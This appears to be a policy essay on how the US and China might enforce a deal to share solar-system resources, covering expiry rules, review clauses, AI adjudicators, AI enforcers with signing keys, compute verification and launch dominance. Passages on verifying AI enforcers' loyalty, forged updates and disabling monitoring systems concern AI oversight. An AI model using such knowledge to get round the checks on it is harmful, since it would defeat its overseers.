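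Both sides would also have a reason to race before the deal expired. Under Nash bargaining, each percentage point added to a country's chance of winning is worth about 95 units at renewal, more than nine times what the country owned when it signed. If both countries speed up equally, they spend resources on a dangerous race without changing the odds. Moorhouse warns that the original deal might then break down.

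He gives no example of this happening, but game theory offers a reason to expect it. In the earlier example of growing in step, cheating yields 10 a year instead of 8, and both sides stay honest because they fear retaliation. In the final year there is no time left to retaliate, so both cheat. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to be honest the year before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first year. Real governments rarely plan so rigidly, and they might behave well to secure a better renewal.

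A random end date would prevent this chain of reasoning. If the deal had a 5% chance of ending each year, it would last 20 years on average, and cooperation in the same example would hold if cheating were detected within seven years, compared with ten for a permanent deal. Few leaders would let a lottery decide when such a treaty ended. Keeping the old terms in force until both sides agreed on new ones would be more practical. The United States could then gain nothing by letting the talks fail, though it might still race in order to break the deal outright. And if the old terms contained a mistake that benefited China, China could refuse to change it forever.

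### Antarctica's thirty years

A review date works much like that last arrangement. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) entered into force on 23 June 1961 and had no expiry date. Article XII, reprinted in English in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975)), allowed any party entitled to attend the treaty's regular meetings to call a review conference after 30 years. A provision like this helps parties correct mistakes they could find only through experience. It also favours whoever likes the existing rules, because those rules continue if the review fails.

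Moorhouse says the signatories included the review partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be, and that including it arguably made the treaty feasible. The historian Beck cites John Heap, a British Foreign Office official, who named "fear of chaos" over rival territorial claims as a principal reason for the treaty. There were seven such claims, and some overlapped. Both explanations could be true, but governments that feared chaos might have signed without a review clause.

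As 1991 approached, the foreword to Frank Klotz's study of Antarctica warned that the Antarctic Treaty could face major revision that year, and possibly even elimination. Nobody called a review conference. Instead, the parties adopted the Madrid Protocol that year and banned mining. States can ask for a review of the ban from 2048, but it has no set expiry date (Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*). In 2016, 29 countries unanimously resolved to keep it (Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban*).

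This is encouraging, but Antarctic minerals have not yet made any country rich, let alone allowed one to outgrow all the others. The treaty also shows how a review can give states a way to leave. If a review conference approves an amendment and the necessary states don't all ratify it within two years, any party may give notice to withdraw. The treaty provides no other way for a party to withdraw on its own initiative. A state that wanted to leave could therefore promote an amendment that it expected another state not to ratify.

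### Votes, and who gets one

An agreement could let a large majority change its rules. The parties could then correct a widely recognised mistake even if a few of them profit from it. With 30 parties and a three-quarters rule, changing the text would take 23 votes and blocking a change would take eight. This favours the status quo. A dominant actor would need to buy off or intimidate only seven other governments to stop a reform it disliked, but 22 to rewrite the agreement in its own favour. Winning over 22 would be harder, but perhaps not impossible for a country that makes all the parties' chips.

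If only the United States and China were parties, any such rule would require unanimity. In a larger group, rivals could insist that an amendment also have the consent of every founder. Under the Madrid Protocol, for example, an amendment after a review needs ratification by three-quarters of the states with full voting rights, including all that had those rights when the protocol was adopted.

The parties would also have to decide how to count votes. If votes depended on wealth, the fastest-growing party would gradually take control of amendments. If they depended on population, a country might create voters by copying digital people. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* similarly warns that people could win later rounds of resource division by cloning themselves. One vote for each founding state would avoid both problems but would ignore later changes in who lives where.

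Amendments could also push weaker parties out. Under the Gesetzblatt der DDR text, some parties that fail to ratify a change within two years count as having withdrawn. In an agreement to divide space, a majority could use such a clause to take a minority's share, unless parties kept their shares after losing membership.

### Asking a wiser judge later

Moorhouse suggests that parties could agree to void a deal if a chosen future AI model finds that they conceived it badly. The model would have to distinguish a real error of judgement from regret about how things turned out. Courts already release people from contracts in extreme cases of duress or mistake, and Moorhouse thinks a wiser society might accept broader grounds. He is mainly concerned about individuals who might sign away their future wealth without understanding its value.

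Between two powers, the clause would favour the winner, because the loser would have no reason to invoke it. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of wrongly voiding the even split after one side has won, which would let that side take everything. The deal would then be worth about 3,400 units to each party at signing, down from 5,000.

A safer clause would let the model replace a faulty term but not reduce either side's share. The parties could also test the model on a version of history in which the other country had won. If the model would void the deal only when the United States was ahead, its decision is probably not based on the reasoning at signing. But the winner might be the only country still able to build a good enough model, and the loser would then have to accept that model or go without a review.

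### Committing less

A cap commits only part of the resources, which limits the damage from every kind of mistake. Moorhouse gives the example of a rule that no individual may stake more than 10% of their eventual claim. Two states could similarly guarantee each other a tenth of the solar system and leave the remaining 80% undecided. This favours the eventual winner, which might end up with 90%.

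It would still give both states most of what they wanted from the deal, if they are as cautious as Moorhouse assumes. The table extends his example at even odds, with the winner taking everything not guaranteed to the loser. As in the earlier estimates, punishment leaves a violator with 1 unit.

| Guaranteed to each side | Value to each side at signing | Minimum *p*, logarithmic utility | Minimum *p*, linear utility |
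| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | None | None |
| 1% | 995 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 7.5% | 50% |

A guaranteed tenth makes the gamble worth 30 times as much, and under logarithmic utility it needs only about a seventh of the enforcement that an even split needs. In the earlier example, a dominant actor reduced the enforcement probability to 2.8%, which was too low to protect an even split but would be enough to protect a tenth. The guarantee would also weaken the motive to race, since the winner would end up with nine times as much as the loser instead of 10,000 times.

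States with linear utility would gain nothing from the guarantee, because a guaranteed 10% does not raise their average share. A winner with 90% of the solar system might also see the remaining 10% as a threat, or as easy to take. Despite these problems, negotiators who doubt their enforcement system should probably design it to protect less.

### Updates for enforcers far away

Forethought's nightwatchmen would receive updates that might add a prohibition everyone had voted for, or warn of a newly discovered way to destroy the universe. These updates correct ignorance about dangers and morality, but they also give an advantage to whoever holds the signing keys.

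The parties could divide that power among ten key holders and require seven signatures. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of falling under a violator's control, the violator would have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of controlling at least seven. But a dominant actor could threaten all ten at once, and their signatures would still be valid.

Distance makes a stolen key more dangerous. If a thief sends a forged update to Proxima Centauri and Earth discovers the theft a month later, the warning will arrive a month after the forgery. The enforcers could wait a year before acting on any update so that a warning had time to arrive, but this would also delay repairs to dangerous bugs by a year. Letting updates add prohibitions but never remove them would also be unsafe, because a dominant actor could forbid whatever its rivals needed to compete.

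Forethought acknowledges that a code can be too hard or too easy to update. It recommends settling the final version only after careful reflection, and says this might mean delaying the probes.

### Rules that nobody can resist

Old agreements usually decay because the people who made them die and their successors lose interest in them or the power to enforce them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, describes how AI could prevent this. A government would train an AI to uphold a constitution, give it authority over the military and police machines, and store copies of it in many places. The government would periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. Two countries could do the same for a treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Verifying this would require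 a much better understanding of how AI models work than anyone has now.

An enforcement system that could not be disobeyed would protect an unjust rule as reliably as a just one. Before the American Civil War, some Northern juries refused to convict people who had clearly broken the law by helping slaves escape. Such a system would have sent every fugitive back. According to *carving up the future*, the line that Spain and Portugal drew through the Americas was meant to divide the whole non-Christian world between them. Perfect enforcement might have kept that division in place to this day.

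The people who write the rules of a space agreement will decide whose interests count. Smaller states may be absent from the talks, and most of the people who will live under the agreement have not been born yet. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* argues that people with a permanently small share would lose much more than luxuries, because energy and computing power will determine how long a person can live. It adds that people who expect shares to be frozen will grab what they can beforehand, take reckless bets, and resist safety measures that might delay their gains. States negotiating permanent shares would have the same incentive.

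### Early deals or delay?

MacAskill argues that we do not yet have the wisdom to decide how to use space resources. He would restrict large-scale extraction and settlement for now, which would keep options open. He also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse after a period such as 20 years unless they are reauthorised, which would limit the harm if the people who made them were wrong. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

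But a delay also needs an agreement that somebody can enforce. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* objects that serious delays can require an infeasible amount of cooperation, because companies want profits and states fear that adversaries will dominate space. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes. The more serious problem for MacAskill is that as we learn more about the future, we also learn who has won. If a 20-year ban expires after that, one country may make the decision alone, even if everyone else has become wiser.

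Moorhouse compares early deals to insurance, which must be bought before lightning strikes the house. He argues that two rivals will share the solar system only while each fears losing it, so waiting to learn more would remove their reason to agree. He also thinks two powers with different values would make a better future than one, because people could compare their systems and each power could trade for what it cared about most.

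Moorhouse argues that such deals generally benefit everyone involved and hurt nobody else. Dividing the solar system between the United States and China does not obviously meet that condition. It would give two countries resources that the 1967 treaty bars any country from appropriating, and nearly 200 others would have no say. He could reply that those other countries would get even less if there were a single winner. That may be true, but then the deal is a lesser evil, and locking it in permanently is harder to justify.

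The two positions overlap. MacAskill also wants the United States to make credible promises to share power and benefits, since 80% of a vast pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. Moorhouse is open to deals that expire, and to deals that settle who owns resources but not how they may use them. Both could accept a deal that guarantees every country a small share, including those outside the talks, and makes all the other rules temporary. The parties would fix the shares while the winner was still unknown.

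The guarantee would have to outlast those temporary rules, or it would be worth little to a country that had lost. Any mistake in it would therefore last too. For example, if the negotiators gave shares only to states that existed when they signed, digital people might have no claim to anything, and any country that wanted to keep its share could veto a correction.

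## Would the mechanisms exist before one actor could disable them?

A guaranteed share protects the loser only if an enforcement system is already working when the winner emerges. The parties would therefore have to invent, negotiate and deploy a mechanism before any actor became able to destroy it, capture it, cut off its supplies, outgrow it or ignore it.

### How close each mechanism is

The technology for checking data centres is further along than most of the other technology needed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions. A year later, Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology in *AI 2040* would be ready in one to two years. He had recently recommended grants to organisations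 developing this technology, so he probably knows the work well but is not a neutral judge of it.

Engineers are still settling the design of AI verification equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes recording a data centre's network traffic and giving the inspecting country only signed fingerprints of the record. The owner would keep the record itself, which contains business secrets and customers' data. This design isn't ready for attackers to test in a laboratory. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost. Traffic inside the building is much heavier, so taps there would probably have to be installed in phases. Another of Cankaya's posts, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that developers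 have mostly agreed on what a minimal working product should do.

A prototype within two years therefore seems plausible, but covering nearly all the world's chips is a much bigger job. *AI 2040* places its deal in 2029, about three years from now. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that the world had the equivalent of roughly 22 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Inspectors would have to check about 20,000 a day to account for all of them in three years, and the stock is still growing. One visit to a large data centre can cover many thousands of chips, so maintaining that average pace is less of a problem than accounting for the last few per cent.

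Critics doubt those last few per cent. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement expects the American and Chinese governments to be able to hide projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders have. If so, coverage would be worst for the two governments that matter most. AI Futures Project's own *Additional research for Plan A* says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and substantial uncertainty remains. The 98.5% figure is best read as one team's guess about a search that nobody has tried.

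Outsiders can already do some of the monitoring without permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images with company announcements for two sites, Khazna's data centre in Ajman and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Such images can show how fast a site is growing, but not what its chips are computing.

| Mechanism | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing | Published estimate of readiness | Who could disable it |
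| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space monitoring | Tracking near Earth, and software that spots unusual satellite behaviour | Sensors in the asteroid belt, surveys of sites before work starts, shared data | Up to five US satellites near the Moon by 2031, if the government buys them | States with anti-satellite weapons, or whoever controls launches |
| Computing verification | Satellite images, basic chip security, designs for network taps | Tested taps, computers that both sides trust, a nearly complete register of chips | Astral Codex Ten: one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance*: a few years | The host government, or anyone with a hidden chip factory |
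| AI adjudicators | A commercial AI arbitrator whose awards need a human's approval | A model that both states accept, and one that stronger AI can't fool | None for disputes between states | The losing state, by ignoring the ruling |
| Automatic penalties | Designs for chips that need licences | Locks that survive a state's attack, and triggers with very few false alarms | Forethought's paper on early deals gives none | An owner with a secret off switch, or a violator too strong to hurt |
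| Joint enforcers | Proposals | AI whose motives both states can verify, and weapons they agree to share | Forethought's paper gives none | Whoever controls updates or supplies, or a party that outgrows it |
| Nightwatchmen | A proposal | Nearly everything, including the superintelligence | Forethought gives no date and says perfect reliability is not achievable today | Whoever sends out a probe without one, or steals the signing keys |

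The mechanisms closest to being ready can detect a violation but can't do much to the violator. Those that might restrain a dominant actor depend on AI that is more capable and more trustworthy than today's systems. *AI 2040* gives a rough idea of how long developing such AI could take, even if governments cooperate. According to Astral Codex Ten, its plan would give AI systems the power to refuse an order to launch nuclear weapons only around 2040, after about a decade of joint research.

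Negotiation takes time too. The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010 after about a year of talks, and inspections began a year after that. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. New START's negotiators could build on more than two decades of mutual missile inspections, so an agreement on something as unfamiliar as AI would probably take more than two years to get from first talks to first inspection.

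### How long until somebody pulls ahead?

*AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not intervene. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete is doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. On that schedule, the first working inspections might start only shortly before they became useless.

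Other forecasters expect much more time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among the institute's experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Under the institute's demanding definition, the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But if 2050 is right, states have time to build and test everything in the table except perhaps the last two rows.

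We can't infer from either date when one actor could overrule the others. Two countries might develop superintelligence within weeks of each other, or one might become dominant through AI that falls short of these definitions. How fast a lead grows once AI is doing the research also matters. MacAskill's best guess is that the intelligence explosion would build up over months or a few years, and he thinks days or weeks are very unlikely.

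*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project plan, estimates that American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead of China's. Its author is unsure whether that lead will grow or be enough for dominance, because China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity production, industrial robots and much other manufacturing. One of the plan's authors replied that neither side of this argument is very confident.

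If AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months can become a much larger lead in technology. If research became ten times faster, a state eight months ahead would have technology that its rival would need almost seven years to develop at today's pace. The leading state could not use some of that technology until factories built what the AI had designed, and China has more factories.

One actor could also become dominant gradually, by growing faster. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The ratio of America's economy to China's would rise by 25% a year, doubling in just over three years and reaching about nine times its starting value after ten. Inspectors might find no violation in that time if the agreement did not limit growth.

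Even in *AI 2040*'s slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that rate, a joint enforcer whose budget arrived a year late would have only about half its planned strength relative to the parties.

### Faster AI shortens both clocks

Waiting for better AI would give the parties better enforcement tools, but the same progress may also make one actor powerful enough to disable them.

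Suppose a joint enforcer needs six years of research at today's pace, followed by three years of negotiation and construction, while the leading state needs ten years of research to become dominant. The enforcer would be ready in nine years, one year before the leading state becomes dominant. Now suppose AI makes all research five times faster but doesn't speed up negotiation or construction. The leading state would then become dominant in two years, but the enforcer wouldn't be ready for 4.2.

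If the parties had already agreed on the rules and built the hardware, they would need only 1.2 years for the research and would again finish in time. These numbers are invented, but they give a reason to begin the slow human work while the technology is still immature. Treaty drafts, chip registers and sensor sites do not depend on superintelligence.

The example also overstates the enforcer's chances, because it assumes that AI helps everyone equally. The leading state will have the best AI first and can choose whether to use it to finish building the enforcer or to extend its own lead. It might share the AI while it still fears losing, but it will have less reason to once it is confident of winning, which is also when the other parties most need the enforcer.

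### The case of launch dominance

One country may soon control nearly all access to space, whatever happens with superintelligence. In the Forethought (2026) podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its reusable rocket, Starship, is flying.

Launch records give some support for this. SpaceX's current rocket, the Falcon 9, flew about 165 times in 2025, while China made around 90 orbital launches in total. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) puts the Falcon 9's capacity to low orbit at 17.5 tonnes, so 165 full loads would be about 2,900 tonnes. If the rest of the world could launch 1,000 tonnes a year, which is probably generous, SpaceX would already have about 74% of global capacity.

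To reach 99%, the United States would need to launch 99,000 tonnes a year. At 100 tonnes per flight, that is 990 Starship flights, or nearly three a day. If reusable Chinese rockets raised the rest of the world's capacity to 5,000 tonnes, the United States would need almost 5,000 flights a year. So the estimate is plausible for a period in which Starship works well and China has no comparable rocket, but much less plausible as a permanent share.

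The cost advantage could be just as important. Forethought's earlier episode *Will we put data centers in space* says orbital data centres depend on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less. SpaceX charges customers about $4,200 per kilogram for a Falcon 9 launch. A country still paying that price would spend about 42 times as much to launch the same sensor as a rival paying $100 per kilogram.

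#### Shutting rivals out

The podcast also discusses whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" by locking its rivals out of space. It might do this with weapons planned for Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The programme includes *space-based interceptors*, satellites that would ram a missile while its engines are still burning.

This constellation does not yet exist, although defence companies want to build it, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk in the American Physical Society's archive, calls such a system technically challenging and enormous. Stein and colleagues estimate that it would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. They conclude it would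 be a poor investment, because Russia and China could easily adopt highly effective countermeasures.

Being bad at stopping missiles does not make the interceptors harmless to other rockets, though. An interceptor's reach is its speed, *v*, multiplied by the time it has to act, *t*, which is the rocket's burn time minus the time needed to detect the launch and respond. If interceptors are spread evenly around the Earth, the number needed to keep one always within reach is roughly

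N = 4R² / (vt)²

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. This is a simplified version of the method Stein and colleagues use. They also allow for the size of the launch area and the latitudes that the constellation has to cover.

Russia's Topol missile burns for about 180 seconds. If the defender takes 45 seconds to respond, an interceptor travelling at 4 km per second, the speed Stein and colleagues consider most feasible, can reach 540 km before the burn ends. The defender then needs about 560 interceptors for every missile that the enemy launches at once from the same area. If the missile burned for only 100 seconds, an option the physicist Richard Garwin raised in 1990, the number would rise to about 3,400.

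Stein and colleagues do not apply the formula to rockets carrying satellites, but it implies that only about 50 interceptors would be needed to keep one within reach of such a rocket. The rocket typically takes around 500 seconds to reach orbit, so an interceptor has much longer to act and can reach 1,820 km. Countries also launch satellites one or a few at a time, so the defender doesn't have to prepare for a hundred at once. A constellation far too small to stop a nuclear attack might therefore still stop a rival from launching replacement sensors.

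The calculation ignores acceleration, misses and decoys, so a real blockade would need more. It would also be an attack on a nuclear power. Parrack and Davidson discuss how rivals might fight back by jamming or hacking the system, using ground-based lasers, or striking American launch sites. A launch lead is vulnerable to such strikes if most launches use a few sites.

Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. Current official statements are consistent with that. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Golden Dome Will Help Create Space Superiority*, Bratton of the US Space Force says that space-based interception opens "a new area" but that he doesn't think planners are going further at this time. But an American promise not to use the interceptors has the same commitment problem as a promise to share the asteroids, because other countries would be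 relying on the restraint of future leaders whose incentives may be very different.

#### Letting satellites run out

A country that controls launches could also disable an enforcement system without attacking it, by refusing to replace its satellites. Low-orbit satellites like those in the planned constellation last about five years, so roughly a fifth of them fail or fall out of orbit each year. If a joint monitoring network used similar satellites and the United States refused to launch replacements, about half the network would be gone within three years. The refusal might not breach the agreement, and SpaceX could describe it as a scheduling problem.

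The parties could protect themselves by requiring spare satellites in orbit and launches from more than one country. Both would cost more than relying on Starship while it is cheap. Spares in low orbit would age along with the satellites they were meant to replace, so it would be safer to keep them on the ground and have an independent rocket to launch them.

The country that dominates launch would not necessarily dominate overall. Parrack and Davidson ask whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. The first country to industrialise space might gain scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failure and better space robots. It could also start building machines from material already in space. A rival's cheaper rockets would then matter less, because most of the first country's new machines would not need to be launched from Earth.

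For now, the United States leads in rockets and China leads in manufacturing, which may help negotiations. A deal is most attractive when neither side knows who will win, and the winner is harder to predict than if one country led in both. Parrack and Davidson also discuss how all of this could shape a US–China grand bargain even if no space race happens.

### Ways to gain time

The 2029 deal in *AI 2040* would gain the most, since it postpones superintelligence by ten years. Governments could use that decade to test adjudicators and build enforcers while neither side was dominant. Astral Codex Ten warns against prolonging the delay, because agreements break down over time. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware that a university could afford.

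*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project plan would let each country cripple the other's AI computing power but has no procedure for settling disputes before it comes to that. In one episode, set in 2031, American and Chinese regulators disagree over a method that would let AI systems keep learning while in use. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban. The critique calls it doubtful that either government would put its economy at its rival's mercy on those terms. Unlike a missile launch, which radar can detect, an AI breakout might have to be identified by a panel of experts whose judgement is disputed.

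The author also thinks China may not want such an invasive deal if it sees itself as a rising power. The scenario's team replies that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want one, and that even a loose arrangement with transparent research would be better than the present situation. The second point seems right, but a loose arrangement is also easier to leave. The adjudicators discussed earlier could partly make up for this if the parties agreed on them before the first crisis.

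MacAskill's convention would require much less. It would be held during a one-month American pause in frontier AI development, and other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to help draft treaties. He wants it triggered early enough that threats such as withholding essential equipment still matter. He also assumes that the United States would be well over a month ahead, so it could pause without losing its lead.

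One month is far less than New START took, so the delegates could finish only treaties that others had mostly drafted beforehand. MacAskill expects much of that work to happen in advance, as it often does before a constitutional convention, and says the month could be extended. The condition that other countries verifiably pause is a bigger difficulty, because some system for checking data centres would have to be working before the convention began. The pause could therefore gain time for the later mechanisms in the table, but not for computing verification.

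Balanced growth could delay dominance for longer by holding back whichever side was growing too fast. *AI 2040* proposes confining AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor closely, because monitoring these zones is easier than measuring two whole economies. But a state might secretly amass what it needed to break away, as Moorhouse fears, so balanced growth also depends on verification that works from the start.

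That leaves mechanisms that states could build with present technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements. States could register chips as they leave the factory, put taps on data centres' outside connections, and photograph construction from orbit. They could also declare every drill and reactor beyond Earth orbit and agree on numerical limits that a human panel could apply. None of this would stop a dominant actor, but detection may be enough while the parties are roughly equal, because the victim can retaliate without a joint army. A simple system would also show which parts of a more ambitious one fail in practice.

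The two governments have taken a small step towards talks. In September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported, with the next exchange due by November. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November but announced no concrete arms control agreement. An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding during an AI emergency, but it doesn't give either country the right to inspect the other's chips or satellites.

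### Would early rules bind?

On the pessimistic view, treaties from this period will have no force because one country will soon have all the power. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway or make AI development an international project, but both possibilities depend on decisions by the country the treaties are supposed to restrain.

Moorhouse is "fairly unsure" whether a great-power deal could be enforced, but "more hopeful than not". He points out that the parties could combine several mechanisms, such as balanced growth and a joint enforcer, but worries that the leaders who would have to approve the most promising ones may find them too strange or untested. In Forethought's paper, he calls resource-sharing between major powers the most promising kind of early deal and also the least tractable.

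He adds that a deal can be worth signing even if it might not hold. In his example of an even split, racing is worth 100 units to each country and a sure deal is worth 5,000. If the deal has only a 50% chance of holding, and its failure would leave the countries in the same race as before, signing is worth about 707 units to each of them on his logarithmic scale. With a 10% chance of holding, it is still worth about 148.

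This assumes that a failed deal leaves both countries where they would have been without it. But a country that trusted the agreement might have cut back its AI projects or let its defences weaken. If failure then meant certain defeat, a deal with a 50% chance of holding would be worth only about 71 units to that country, less than the race. The deal would need at least a 54% chance of holding to be worth signing. A cautious government would therefore sign but keep its AI projects going as insurance, and those projects would bring forward the day when somebody could break the agreement.
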